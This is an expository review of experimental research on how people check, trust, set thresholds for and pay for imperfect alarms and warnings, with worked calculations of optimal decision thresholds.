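Two further experiments by Manzey and colleagues made checking more burdensome in different ways. In the first, 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which lengthened a check from about 8 seconds to about 14. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern across the five groups stayed the same. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

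Manzey and colleagues take this as evidence that the habit of checking is stable. But the longer check does not seem to have lowered people's scores much. They averaged 59 correct orders in their only block, the same as participants in the previous experiment did in their first block. Perhaps they worked faster between checks, or used time that would otherwise have been idle. They had little reason to give up checking if they could do more of it and lose almost no points.

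In the other experiment, a different set of 60 students had a third task, which was to replace the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Each exchange took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. On average, the students sent about 50 correct orders and completed about 12 coolant exchanges, for a total of roughly 163 points. Students with only two tasks had earned about 88 points per block from orders alone, so time away from other work now lost students many more points.

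This led people to ignore most alarms when only 10% were true, and three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90% of them. When 70% of alarms were true, people answered most of them without checking. Checking remained the most common response when 30% or 50% of alarms were true, where it is most useful. When 7% of green lights were wrong, the share that people checked fell from about 40% to about 9%.

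A heavier workload therefore moved people closer to the best policy, at least for the most and least reliable alarms. The participants kept doing the alarm task and saved time mainly where a check was least likely to change their decision, as someone weighing the cost of checking would. They may also have had less attention to spare. Bliss and Dunn found in 2000 that a high workload makes people ignore more alarms when many are false.

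People are also more likely to answer nearly all or nearly none of their alarms when they cannot check them. In a review of several of his own studies, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, Bliss found that up to 52% of people did this when they could not check, compared with at most 12% when they could. Answering all or none is usually the best strategy available to someone who has no further information.

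### The same points under a more frightening name

The penalty for a miss never changed in the simulated plant. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) also kept the points fixed in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, but varied how serious the task sounded. They showed 72 students blurry pictures of nine digits for one second each and asked whether the number 3 was among them. A cueing system also displayed an answer, which was sometimes wrong. Students gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost 10 for a wrong one. They could give up 2 points to look at the picture for another three seconds before deciding.

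Half the students were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which used red and green cues. The others were told they were sorting two kinds of tissue with a decision aid, which used dark and light blue. Under both descriptions, a right answer was worth 20 points more than a wrong one, so spending points on a second look raised the expected score if it improved the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

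Students who thought they were screening for cancer took more second looks than students given the tissue version. The difference came mainly from those whose system was prone to false alarms, with 60% of its "target" cues correct. These students took more second looks than any other group in the cancer version and fewer than any other group in the tissue version. The description made no real difference for students whose system was prone to misses or made both kinds of error equally often.

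It is hard to know which students were closer to the best policy, because that depends on how much the extra three seconds helped them. But the points justified the same amount of checking in both versions, so at least one group must have checked too much or too little. The groups were small, with about 12 students for each combination of system and description, and the cancer version differed in its colours and labels as well as its story. Wiczorek and Meyer advise caution in interpreting the results.

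The students also tended to take a second look when the system indicated no target, even when both kinds of cue were right 80% of the time. This also happened in the tissue version, where neither answer was supposed to be dangerous. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that their materials were responsible, because students were looking for a 3 whatever the story and may have felt that missing one was worse than seeing one that wasn't there.

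### Changing the penalty itself

Few experiments of this kind have directly changed how much people lose by making an error or by checking. In one that changed both, 16 people aged 65 to 74 and 16 aged 18 to 28 did a counting task with an imperfect decision aid. On each trial they could accept the aid's answer or do the count themselves, so doing the count was equivalent to checking an alarm.

As the penalty for errors rose, people accepted the aid's answer less often, which makes sense if counting is more accurate. The younger adults adjusted more than the older ones. People reportedly relied on the aid more when the penalty for checking was smaller, which is puzzling because a smaller penalty is a reason to rely on it less. Overall, both age groups accepted the aid's answer less often than the penalties justified, and so did too much of the work themselves, like the students who inspected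 nearly every 10% alarm.

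## Setting an alarm's threshold when misses or false alarms are costly

Users can adjust the sensitivity of many alarms. Botzer and colleagues describe a cook who makes the smoke alarm less sensitive before a stir-fry, and a quality-control team that makes its fault detector more sensitive after damaged goods have reached customers. Such a setting is more useful to researchers than a decision to answer or ignore a single alarm, because it is a number on a scale and so shows how far a person moved it as well as in which direction.

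In two experiments, Botzer and colleagues changed the penalties for misses and false alarms and recorded where people set the alarm's threshold. Their results are the clearest measurement of how much people move the threshold when the penalties change.

### Reversing the penalties

In the first experiment, 72 industrial engineering students decided whether to make or discard each of a series of products. A simulated detector measured the density of each product's raw material and showed a red light if the reading was above a threshold and a green light if below. The students had no other information about the product. They set the threshold by placing a line on a bar, and could move it after every ten products. They could take as long as they liked to choose.

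In two of the four batches, students lost 120 points for making a faulty product and 50 for discarding a sound one. In the other two, the penalties were reversed. Faults occurred in either 15% or 85% of products, and the screen showed both the fault rate and the penalties. Correct decisions earned nothing, so students could only limit their losses. They could earn up to about $7, depending on their total score.

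When misses cost 120 and false alarms 50, discarding a product is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 29% (50/170). With the penalties reversed, the chance must be above 71%. Botzer and colleagues measured thresholds as the natural logarithm of β, so zero is neutral and a higher number means the detector needs stronger evidence before it shows red. Reversing the penalties should have moved the setting by 1.75, and changing the fault rate by 3.47, according to the formula for the optimal threshold.

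The adjustment share is the shift people made divided by the shift they should have made, both on this logarithmic scale. These are the results, averaged over 69 students after Botzer and colleagues excluded three who had left the threshold at one end of the bar for a whole batch:

| Change | Average settings | Shift made | Best shift | Adjustment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From costly misses to costly false alarms | 0.00 to 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.75 | 26% |
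| From 85% faulty to 15% faulty | −0.72 to 1.19 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 55% |

Students moved the threshold in the right direction both times, but they made only about a quarter of the adjustment the penalties required. They acted as if the break-even probabilities were 44% and 56% instead of 29% and 71%.

Students' adjustment to fault rates improved a little with practice, as the gap between their settings for rare and common faults grew slightly over the four blocks of ten products in each batch. Botzer and colleagues saw no similar improvement in how students responded to the penalties, even though students saw after every decision how many points they had lost. However, forty products is not much practice, and a student who caught most of the faults would have lost points for a miss only a few times.

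### Information that helped with fault rates only

The students were in three groups. The first saw only the penalties and the fault rate. The second could also see, for any threshold they were considering, the share of faulty products that would get a red light and the share of sound products that would get a green light. The third saw predictive values instead, meaning the share of red lights and the share of green lights that would be correct.

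Botzer and colleagues give average thresholds for the second and third groups, and the overall averages make it possible to work out the first. The adjustment shares are very different:

| Information shown | Response to penalties | Response to fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties and fault rate only | 25% | 27% |
| Shares of faulty and sound products classed correctly | 43% | 34% |
| Predictive values | 10% | 105% |

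Only the students who saw predictive values took probabilities more seriously than penalties, and they account for the entire gap between the overall figures of 26% and 55%. The other two groups responded about equally to both, and too little to both. The differences in the first column may be due to chance, since Botzer and colleagues found no reliable effect of information on how students responded to penalties.

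When Botzer and colleagues asked students how they had chosen a threshold, many said they had looked for a setting that gave about 95% confidence in one kind of result and about 85% in the other. The effect of this rule depends on which percentages a person sees. When faults are rare, many red lights are false unless the threshold is high, so a student who wants most red lights to be true has to raise it a long way. But the shares of faulty and sound products that the detector classifies correctly don't depend on how common faults are, so a student who wants both shares to be high will stay close to a neutral threshold whatever the fault rate.

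If students did follow this rule, those who saw predictive values responded well to the fault rate partly by accident, because getting the respectable percentages they wanted required about the right adjustment. All the students had taken statistics courses, where 95% is a conventional standard, so other people might use a different rule or none.

The rule works badly when a danger is rare and missing it is costly, the situation many warnings are meant for. In the batch with 15% faults and costly misses, the best threshold was 0.86. Students who saw predictive values set it at 1.72 on average, high enough to miss 29% of the faults instead of the optimal 18%. Those who saw how many faulty and sound products the detector classified correctly set it at 0.38, which was too low but slightly less costly than 1.72.

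Botzer and colleagues point out that the problem would be much worse with very rare faults. Suppose one product in 1,000 is faulty and an operator requires at least 80% of red lights to indicate real faults. The operator would have to set the threshold so high that this detector caught only about 4% of the faults.

### A fairer comparison

One difficulty with the first experiment is that changing the fault rate called for twice as large an adjustment to the threshold as reversing the penalties. In a second experiment, with 57 students, Botzer and colleagues made the two adjustments equal. They started with a batch with 30% faults and penalties of 50 for a miss and 120 for a false alarm. They then either raised the fault rate to 85% or cut the false-alarm penalty to 9. Either change should have lowered the threshold by about 2.6.

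Students who saw how many faulty and sound products the detector classified correctly made 33% of the adjustment for the fault rate and 35% of the adjustment for the penalty. Those who saw predictive values made 113% of the adjustment for the fault rate and 35% of the adjustment for the penalty. The second experiment supports the idea that people adjust too little for both probabilities and penalties, and to about the same degree, unless they see predictive values, which improve only their response to probabilities.

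Even with predictive values on the screen, students lowered the threshold by about 0.9 when the penalty for false alarms became small. This makes it less likely that they were ignoring the penalties altogether. Botzer and colleagues suggest that a fault rate of 30% was moderate enough for students to accept less impressive predictive values in order to take the penalties into account.

### How many points did this lose them?

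Misplaced thresholds matter only if they make people worse off. The hit rates that Botzer and colleagues give imply that the average reading for a faulty product was about 2.5 standard deviations above the average for a sound one. From this it is possible to calculate what someone would lose by choosing thresholds in different ways and obeying every light:

| Way of setting the threshold in the first experiment | Points lost per product |
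|---|---|
| Best setting for each batch | 4.9 |
| Adjust fully to the fault rate and ignore the penalties | 5.6 |
| Adjust fully to the penalties and ignore the fault rate | 7.9 |
| Leave the threshold at neutral | 9.0 |
| What students lost on average | 10.0 |

On average, students lost more points than if they had never changed the threshold. Students who saw predictive values lost the fewest, 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for those who saw how many products the detector classified correctly and 11.8 for those who saw neither.

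The average thresholds were much better than these scores suggest, but individual settings varied widely. Their standard deviation was about 2, which is more than the whole adjustment that reversing the penalties required. A few very bad settings can lose many points. For example, with 15% faults and heavily penalized false alarms, the best threshold is 2.6, which loses about 4 points per product. A threshold of zero loses 12, and a threshold of −2 loses 33.

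Students also disobeyed 5% to 10% of the lights. Botzer and colleagues argue that they should have followed them all, which is correct if the threshold is set sensibly, but not always otherwise. In the same batch, a student who left the threshold at neutral would have seen red lights that were correct only 60% of the time. Discarding a product was worthwhile only if the light was correct more than 71% of the time, so that student should have ignored the red lights. Students may therefore have disobeyed some lights to make up for their own bad settings.

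Botzer and colleagues recommend that designers calculate thresholds and set them automatically where they can. The scores support this, at least where the designer knows the fault rate and the penalties. If users' costs differ, a single automatic setting will be wrong for some of them.

### A break-even probability of 10% becomes 36%

To illustrate how an adjustment share of 26% might affect responses to warnings, suppose a person judges the chance of danger correctly but makes only 26% of the adjustment that the costs require. If the correct break-even probability is 10%, they should act when the odds of danger are better than 1 to 9. Going 26% of the way from even odds to 1 to 9 on a logarithmic scale gives odds of 1 to 9^0.26, or about 1 to 1.8. The person therefore acts only when the probability of danger is above 36%.

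| Correct break-even probability | Break-even probability the person uses | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | Ignores warnings worth heeding |
| 10% | 36% | Ignores warnings worth heeding |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 80% | 59% | Heeds warnings not worth heeding |
| 95% | 68% | Heeds warnings not worth heeding |

If ignoring a true alarm costs 100 and responding to any alarm costs 10, a person who ignores 100 alarms that are true 20% of the time loses 2,000. Responding to all of them would have cost 1,000. If responding costs 80, a person who answers 100 alarms that are true 70% of the time loses 8,000, when ignoring them all would have cost 7,000.

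This mistake is different from the over-response to rare dangers described at the start, where a person doesn't allow enough for how uncommon the danger is. Here the person knows exactly how likely the danger is and still responds too often when acting is expensive. If someone makes both mistakes, the two could partly cancel out or add up.

The figures in the table are only illustrative. Botzer and colleagues tested penalties in a ratio of 2.4 to 1, and people might respond differently to 99 to 1. The second experiment included a ratio of more than 5 to 1 and produced a slightly higher share, so there is no sign that the share falls as the stakes become more unequal. People who choose whether to pay for protection against a loss show a similar compression. The calculation also assumes costs stay fixed. *Time-variant payoffs and signal detection theory* (Biegler and Brandtzæg, 2024) shows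 that if payoffs change while a decision is under way, the best bias can be in the opposite direction.

### Do small errors cost too little to matter?

Perhaps people adjust too little because they have little to gain by adjusting further. *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) makes this argument about laboratory experiments in general. If you plot a person's expected winnings against the threshold they use, the curve is usually flat near the top, so a fairly large error in setting the threshold reduces their expected winnings only slightly.

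They calculated that a threshold one standard deviation from the best one usually reduces a person's winnings by only about 10% when both kinds of error cost the same and both possibilities are equally common. Even someone who picks a new break-even probability at random on every trial loses no more than about 12% if all strengths of evidence are equally common.

The first experiment by Botzer and colleagues fits this argument well. A student who ignored the penalties would have lost only 0.6 points more per product than with the best settings, while one who ignored the fault rate would have lost 2.9 points more. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards gave a similar explanation for a 1966 study by Ulehla and Schmaltz, in which people responded more to how common each possibility was than to the payoffs. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards argued that changing how common each possibility is affects the steepness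 of the curve as well as the location of its peak.

It would also explain a result from a 1998 experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, which Botzer and colleagues describe. People who set their own warning thresholds moved them in the wrong direction about 30% of the time, yet did nearly as well as people whose thresholds a computer had set at the optimum.

A loss of 10% can be misleading, though, because it depends on the baseline. An observer who is right 93% of the time with the best threshold would be right 84% of the time if the threshold moved by one standard deviation. The observer's winnings would fall by 10%, but mistakes would more than double, from 7% to 16%. The number of mistakes is what matters when they are missed fires or needless evacuations.

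Von Winterfeldt and Edwards admitted that nobody had yet done the experiments to isolate the effect of flat curves. They recommended raising the stakes and mentioned an experiment in which people could win or lose up to $10 on a single response. If low stakes were the whole explanation, people should adjust much better when a mistake costs them a lot.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, 319 people saw two squares for 0.3 seconds and judged which contained more dots. On some trials, a message told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct as the other. On others, both sides were equally likely, but a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other. An ideal observer would shift the threshold by the same amount in both cases.

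Going by the median thresholds, people made 70% to 79% of the best adjustment when one side was more likely, but only 28% to 41% when one side was worth more points. The flatness of the expected-score curve cannot explain this difference, because the curve has the same shape in both cases. Every difference in expected score is twice as large when one side is worth three points, so people had more to lose by ignoring the rewards.

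People were told that one side was three times more likely than the other, but that side was correct on only 66% of trials, or about twice as often as the other. They received no feedback during the task, and their thresholds stayed the same from the first half of the experiment to the second, so they probably kept believing the message.

### Wanting to be right

Leaning towards the more likely answer makes people right more often, while leaning towards the better-paid answer earns them more but makes them right less often. Someone who cares about accuracy as well as pay will therefore respond more to probabilities than to rewards, as people did in the dots experiment. Locke and Robinson credit Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil with the idea that people compromise between accuracy and earnings.

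This explains the gap between the two kinds of message better than flat curves do. But a person who cared only about accuracy would have adjusted fully to the odds, and people fell 21% to 30% short, so something else must have limited their adjustment.

The evidence from the fault detector is mixed. Students who saw predictive values behaved much as accuracy-seekers would, adjusting fully to the fault rate and hardly at all to the penalties. Of the models Botzer and colleagues compared, the one that maximizes correct decisions fitted this group best. But these students' own descriptions suggest they were following the 95% and 85% rule instead. Students in the other groups adjusted to the fault rate by only about a third of the required amount, so they can't have been pursuing accuracy very effectively.

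The wish to be right would matter a lot for warnings with a low break-even probability, such as those from smoke detectors. Heeding these warnings properly can mean responding to many false alarms. Each response to a false alarm looks like a mistake afterwards, so someone who dislikes making mistakes may prefer to do nothing.

People may also dislike giving the same answer over and over. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards describe experiments from 1960 and 1961 in which people's thresholds were off in the direction that made the numbers of the two answers more equal. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* raises the same possibility about a memory test in which the best policy was to give the same answer almost every time.

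But this kind of boredom can't explain why people adjusted too little in the dots experiment. Messages favouring the left and right sides came up equally often and in random order, so people could follow them without repeating themselves.

### Probabilities and rewards as people see them

A third explanation is that people make sensible decisions based on distorted probabilities and rewards. Ackermann and Landy (2015), in *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, gave people a visual detection task in which both the probability of a target at each location and the rewards varied. As in the other experiments, people shifted their thresholds too little. A model in which people weighted probabilities and rewards subjectively, instead of taking them at face value, best predicted the shifts.

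Misjudged probabilities can explain why people respond too little to a fault rate, but not why they respond too little to penalties. The formula for the best threshold adds the logarithm of the odds to the logarithm of the payoff ratio. A student who mistakes a 15% fault rate for 25% will therefore set the threshold too low by the same amount whichever penalty is larger, so the difference between the two settings will still be 1.75.

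The students may not have misjudged the fault rate. All three groups saw it on the screen, and the group given predictive values adjusted to it fully. The other two groups more likely had trouble working out how the fault rate should affect the threshold. Something similar may happen when people judge by eye. In *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports*, people gave too little weight to prior information when deciding what they had seen, but used it better when reporting their confidence, so they seem to have had the information when they made the decision.

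Distorted values better explain the weak response to penalties. Economists and psychologists often assume that the felt value of an amount is that amount raised to an exponent below 1. Locke and Robinson show how this would pull a threshold towards neutral. When correct decisions are worth nothing, as they were for the fault detector, the adjustment share for penalties equals this exponent.

A share of 26% would require a power of 0.26. A loss of 120 points would then feel only about 26% worse than a loss of 50, although it is 140% larger. That seems too extreme to be the whole explanation, particularly for points that students could convert into a few dollars. Locke and Robinson use a power of 0.25 as an example of strong insensitivity to reward.

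People may also overrate their own ability. Someone who thinks their eyesight is better than it is will trust what they see and pay less attention to both probabilities and rewards. Locke and Robinson list this as a possible cause of conservative thresholds. It could explain why people in the dots experiment adjusted too little even when they were told which side was more likely, but not why they adjusted so much less for rewards.

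### Evidence that people adjust well

Some researchers have found that people adjust almost perfectly. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, asked people to find a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied how often the object was present and how much people gained by detecting it or lost by missing it. They argue that earlier researchers found poor adjustment because those researchers had assumed people perceive rewards in proportion to their size. After allowing for how people actually perceived the rewards, the team concluded that people maximized their expected reward.

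This strongly challenges the claim that people are bad at combining costs with evidence, but it is a weaker challenge to the claim that they respond too little to costs. If a safety manager sets a penalty of 120 points and an operator feels it as 60, the operator may choose the perfect threshold for a penalty of 60 and still miss too many faults, which for the manager is the same result as a poor decision.

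A follow-up, *Optimal rewarding harvesting in complex visual environments* (2010), extended the finding to scenes with several targets and concluded that people could collect rewards optimally even under time pressure. People also behaved nearly optimally in Getty's experiment with tracking and warnings, although it used only one set of payoffs. Visual search and tracking may make this easier because they give people many quick decisions to learn from. By contrast, Botzer and colleagues gave their students only 40 products with each combination of penalties and fault rate, and asked them to translate those numbers into a position on an unfamiliar scale.

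People can also adjust poorly to rewards when making quick visual decisions. In *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, the rewards did not affect one participant's choices. The other four favoured the better-paid answer, but not by the optimal amount, especially when they had to respond after a short delay.

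## Paying five dollars to avoid losing twenty

Botzer and colleagues asked students to turn penalties and fault rates into a position on an unfamiliar scale, which may partly explain why the students adjusted so little. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, gave people an easier problem. They told people the odds of a loss and the price in dollars of avoiding it, then asked whether they wanted to pay, first without a warning and then with one.

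The experiment took place at the University of Arkansas, with 105 people in late 2021 and 102 in late 2025, most of them students. Each person had $25 to lose, plus a $5 fee for turning up. A computer drew a ball from a box, and the screen showed how many of the balls were black and how many were white. A black ball cost the person $20 unless they had bought protection, which cost $5 and prevented the whole loss. Buying protection therefore broke even, on average, when the chance of a black ball was 25%.

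Everyone did four tasks of six rounds each. In the first, they decided whether to buy protection without any hint about the ball, and in the second they decided with a hint. In the third, they estimated the chance of a black ball given a hint, and in the fourth they said how much they would pay for a hint. At the end, the computer picked one of the 24 rounds at random and paid people based on what they did in it, which gave them a reason to take every round seriously. They earned $25.50 on average.

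### Protection without a warning

In the first task, the chance of a black ball rose from 5% to 30% in steps of five percentage points. Protection cost $5 and prevented an average loss of $2 when the risk was 10% and $6 when it was 30%. Most people made the better choice at both levels, with 13% buying protection at 10% risk and 70% buying it at 30%. (Elsewhere the paper gives these figures as 15% and 65%.)

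This is much better than the fault-detector results would suggest. If people had made only 26% of the adjustment that these costs require, they would not have protected until the risk passed 43%, and hardly anyone would have protected at 30%. People may do better when they can see the probability on the screen. But some people also dislike risk enough to pay extra to avoid it, which could hide a weak response to the costs. And because the risks stopped at 30%, some people may have protected by then only because they felt they ought to start at some point.

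Individuals differed a lot. About 29% started paying for protection when the risk was still 15% or less, which suggests that they were averse to risk. About 30% switched back and forth as the risk rose, although most of these skipped only one step and were probably not paying attention.

### Hints from gremlins

In the second task, a cartoon gremlin gave people a hint about the ball's colour. Honest gremlins always told the truth, "black-swamp" gremlins always said the ball was black, and "white-swamp" gremlins always said it was white. The screen showed a group of gremlins, and the computer chose one at random to give the hint without revealing which.

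The make-up of the group determines the error rates. If one gremlin in five always says black, a white ball produces a false alarm 20% of the time. If one in five always says white, a black ball is missed 20% of the time. Ugarov and colleagues used 12 different groups and boxes with 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% black balls. Each participant saw two boxes, with three groups for each, and decided in advance whether to buy protection after a "black" hint and after a "white" one.

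Some hints were conclusive even when the group included dishonest gremlins. Black-swamp gremlins never say white, so if they are the only dishonest gremlins in the group, a white hint must come from an honest gremlin and the ball must be white. Likewise, a black hint must be true if the only dishonest gremlins are ones that always say white.

| Hint | Dishonest gremlins in the group | Average chance of a black ball | People who protected | Best rate of protection |
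|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Black | Some always say white | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Black | Some always say black | 51% | 81% | 88% |
| Black | Both kinds | 54% | 88% | 92% |
| White | None | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| White | Some always say black | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| White | Some always say white | 12% | 24% | 6% |
| White | Both kinds | 11% | 41% | 8% |

After a warning that made the loss certain, about one person in six refused to pay $5 to avoid losing $20. After an all-clear that ruled the loss out, 28% still paid if the group included gremlins that gave false alarms. Both the under-response and the over-response occurred in the same task at the same prices.

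Failing to pay $5 to prevent a certain $20 loss wastes $15, and paying when no loss is possible wastes $5. At the rates in the table, these mistakes cost people an average of $2.10 to $2.60 per conclusive warning, and $1.40 per conclusive all-clear from a group prone to false alarms.

Carelessness can explain only part of this. People made more than three times as many mistakes after an honest "black" as after an honest "white", whereas occasional misclicks would have produced about as many after each. Some people also seem to have thought that protection guarded against dishonest gremlins rather than black balls. One wrote, "If there were only honest gremlins then I never protected," and several others described much the same rule.

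People's responses to all-clears from groups with both kinds of dishonest gremlin were just as odd. When 10% or 20% of the balls in the box were black, a white hint from such a group left an average risk of 5%, and buying protection was never worthwhile, yet a third of people bought it. Only 13% did when they had no hint and the risk was twice as high. Hearing good news from a doubtful source apparently made people more willing to pay for protection than hearing nothing.

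In the simulated chemical plant, by contrast, most people whose green lights were usually wrong kept trusting them at least some of the time. The results may differ because people could plainly see that the gremlins were dishonest, whereas those in the plant had to learn from experience how often a green light was wrong.

### What people believed about the hints

People's estimates of the chance of a black ball were wrong in the same directions. When a group that could give false alarms but could not miss a black ball hinted white, the chance was zero, but people put it at 21% on average. When a group that could miss a black ball but could not give false alarms hinted black, the chance was 100%, but people put it at 62%.

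The second error is larger but does less harm, because someone who believes the risk is 62% should still pay $5 to avoid losing $20. That may be why 86% paid for protection after these hints even though many of them were unsure that the hint was true.

For hints that left real doubt, Ugarov and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to the share of black balls in the box and to the hint, using the same kind of logarithmic scale as the adjustment shares in the threshold experiments. A person who combined the two correctly would score 1 for each. People scored about 0.27 for the share of black balls and about 0.45 for the hint, so they gave too little weight both to how common the danger was and to the warning.

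Mistaken beliefs explain only part of the needless protection. Among people facing the same true risk, those who saw a white hint bought protection about 9 percentage points more often when the false alarm rate was 10 points higher. The difference fell to about 5 points after adjusting for each person's stated beliefs, so some people who gave a low estimate of the risk still paid to avoid it.

### The value of a warning

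The last task measured demand for warnings by asking people the most they would pay, from $0 to $5, for a hint from a given group. The computer then drew a price at random. If it was no higher than their maximum, they paid the drawn price and got the hint. Otherwise they had to decide about protection without one. Under these rules, nobody gains by overstating or understating what a hint is worth to them.

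For someone who cares only about average earnings, a hint is worth whatever it saves. Let P be the chance of a black ball. Without a hint, the best policy costs either C or P × L, whichever is less. A person who follows the hint pays C after every "black" and loses L whenever the group misses a black ball. So

value = (the smaller of C and P × L) − C × P(black hint) − L × P × (miss rate)

or zero, if this comes out negative. These are the values for three of the groups:

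| Chance of a black ball | All honest | One in three always says black | One in three always says white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 20% | $3.00 | $1.67 | $2.00 |
| 30% | $3.50 | $2.33 | $2.00 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $1.67 | $0.00 |

False alarms do more damage than misses when black balls are rare, because most of the balls are white and only a white ball can produce a false alarm. Misses do more damage when black balls are common. Each unit of increase in the false alarm rate reduces the value by (1 − P) × C, and each unit of increase in the miss rate reduces it by P × (L − C). These reductions are equal when P is C/L, the break-even probability, which here is 25%. False alarms should matter three times as much as misses at a risk of 10%, and a third as much at 50%.

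### What people would pay

On average, people offered roughly what the hints were worth, but many individual offers were far too high or too low. Only 22% were within 50 cents of the hint's value. A quarter were too high by at least $1, and another quarter were too low by at least 83 cents. People offered more as black balls became more common, from an average of 86 cents when 10% of the balls were black to $2.10 when 50% were. But hints are worth most at 30%, when it is hardest to know what to do without one.

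People were willing to pay less for worse hints, but the amount did not fall as much as it should have. They also gave about equal weight to the false alarm rate and the miss rate, whatever the risk. As a result, they underweighted false alarms when danger was rare and misses when it was common.

The evidence is strongest when danger is rare. At risks of 10% and 20%, for each extra dollar that false alarms were expected to cost, people lowered the price they would pay for the hint by 58 cents less than its value fell. For misses, they lowered it by only 2 cents too little. These estimates are for people who neither avoided nor sought risk and whose beliefs were fairly accurate. At 30% and 50%, the shortfalls were 30 cents for false alarms and 37 cents for misses, a difference too small to mean much. Misses stand out at high risk mainly because each one-point rise in the miss rate then costs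 more, so the same shortfall per dollar leads to a bigger error in the price people would pay.

Part of the pattern may come from the task's design. Nobody could offer less than nothing, so any mistake in pricing a worthless hint made the offer too high. Hints from groups prone to false alarms were worth little or nothing at a risk of 10%, as were those from groups prone to misses at 50%. Ugarov and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that allows for limits on the answers. The 58 cents fell to 45, and the difference between false alarms and misses at low risk remained.

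Most alarms guard against rare dangers, so the result for low risks matters most in practice. People who give too little weight to false alarms will buy an alarm that is too sensitive and may later ignore it. Ugarov and colleagues mention the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where the general alarm was off because managers did not want false alarms waking people at 3 a.m. A blowout there killed 11 workers in 2010. False alarms can also burden other people, for example where the law requires firefighters to answer every automatic alarm in a commercial building.

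### Is it risk aversion, or bad arithmetic?

Someone who hates losses might reasonably accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, so Ugarov and colleagues used the first task to classify people as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Risk-averse people's prices for the hints fell about as fast as the hints' value, while the other two groups' prices fell too slowly. But the difference between false alarms and misses at low risk remained after allowing for these attitudes. Risk aversion also cannot explain why 28% of people paid for protection when they had no risk to avoid.

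Mistakes in revising a probability after a hint do not explain the prices either. People whose estimates were more accurate than average were no better at lowering their price as errors became more costly.

Other explanations don't fit the results much better. People's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight might explain why they worry about misses when danger is rare, but not why they neglect misses when danger is common. Some people may enjoy having information even if they can't use it. In 295 of 1,242 cases, people offered money for a hint that would not have changed their decision about protection. But they would have learned the result almost immediately anyway, so they had little time to enjoy knowing it early. Allowing for people who expected to misuse the hint also made little difference.

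Ugarov and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that many people do not distinguish false alarms from misses. Such people trust the group less the more dishonest gremlins it contains, without considering which way those gremlins would mislead them. This would produce the same reaction to both error rates at every level of risk. It would also explain why gremlins that can only say black made people doubt a white hint.

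When asked how they had decided whether to buy protection, 70 of 206 people mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins. One person's strategy was "to only buy protection if there was a white or black gremlin". Xu found a related problem in *Revealed preferences over experts and quacks and failures of contingent reasoning*. According to Ugarov and colleagues, many people in that study chose useless tests over useful ones, partly because they confused the two kinds of error.

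This is the most convincing explanation, but it probably does not apply to everyone. Several people worked out correctly that a white hint could not have come from a black-swamp gremlin. When a hint was conclusive, 78% of people's estimates were exactly right. A minority who treat all dishonest gremlins alike could produce much of the average result. The written accounts are also about buying protection, and nobody asked people how they decided what to pay for a hint. Ugarov and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of attitudes to risk and distorted probabilities could, by chance, make people react equally to the two error rates.

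If the explanation is right, showing people how many false alarms and misses to expect, rather than the error rates alone, should help. Ugarov and colleagues cite studies in which medical professionals made better decisions when they saw test results as expected frequencies. Predictive values similarly helped students who were setting a fault detector, but only in responding to the fault rate.

### Weak signals and strong ones

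Other research suggests that mistakes about a warning depend on how strong it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue that people usually know which way news should move their beliefs but not how far, so they treat all news as closer to medium strength than it is, making too much of weak signals and too little of strong ones.

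Their main evidence comes from an experiment with 500 people that Thaler (2021) first reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals, Underinference from Strong Signals*. A computer chose one of two decks of cards with equal probability. One deck had more spades and the other had correspondingly more diamonds. People saw one card and estimated the chance that it came from each deck. The card was stronger evidence when the decks were more lopsided, ranging from almost useless to about 95% reliable.

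People overreacted to cards that were less than about 64% reliable and underreacted to the rest. The curve that Thaler fitted to their answers implies these estimates:

| Correct estimate after seeing the card | Typical estimate |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

People treated the weakest cards as about twice as strong as they were, but those cards were so weak that the error had little effect on their estimates. Underreaction to strong evidence changes estimates more and is more likely to change a decision. In the example at the start, an alarm raised the chance of danger from 2% to 15%, and the break-even probability was 10%. If people discounted that alarm as much as they discounted a card of the same strength, they would put the chance at 9% and ignore an alarm worth answering. This calculation extends the result well beyond the experiment's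 conditions and assumes that people fully account for how rare the danger is. If they gave that too little weight, as they did with the gremlins, their estimate would be higher.

Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the starting odds, and again when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning an imaginary game. The fans overreacted to a basket in the first quarter and underreacted to one in the fourth. Prices in betting and financial markets also moved too much when the outcome was far off, and by the right amount or too little when it was near. These markets involve large sums, so low stakes in the laboratory do not fully explain the pattern.

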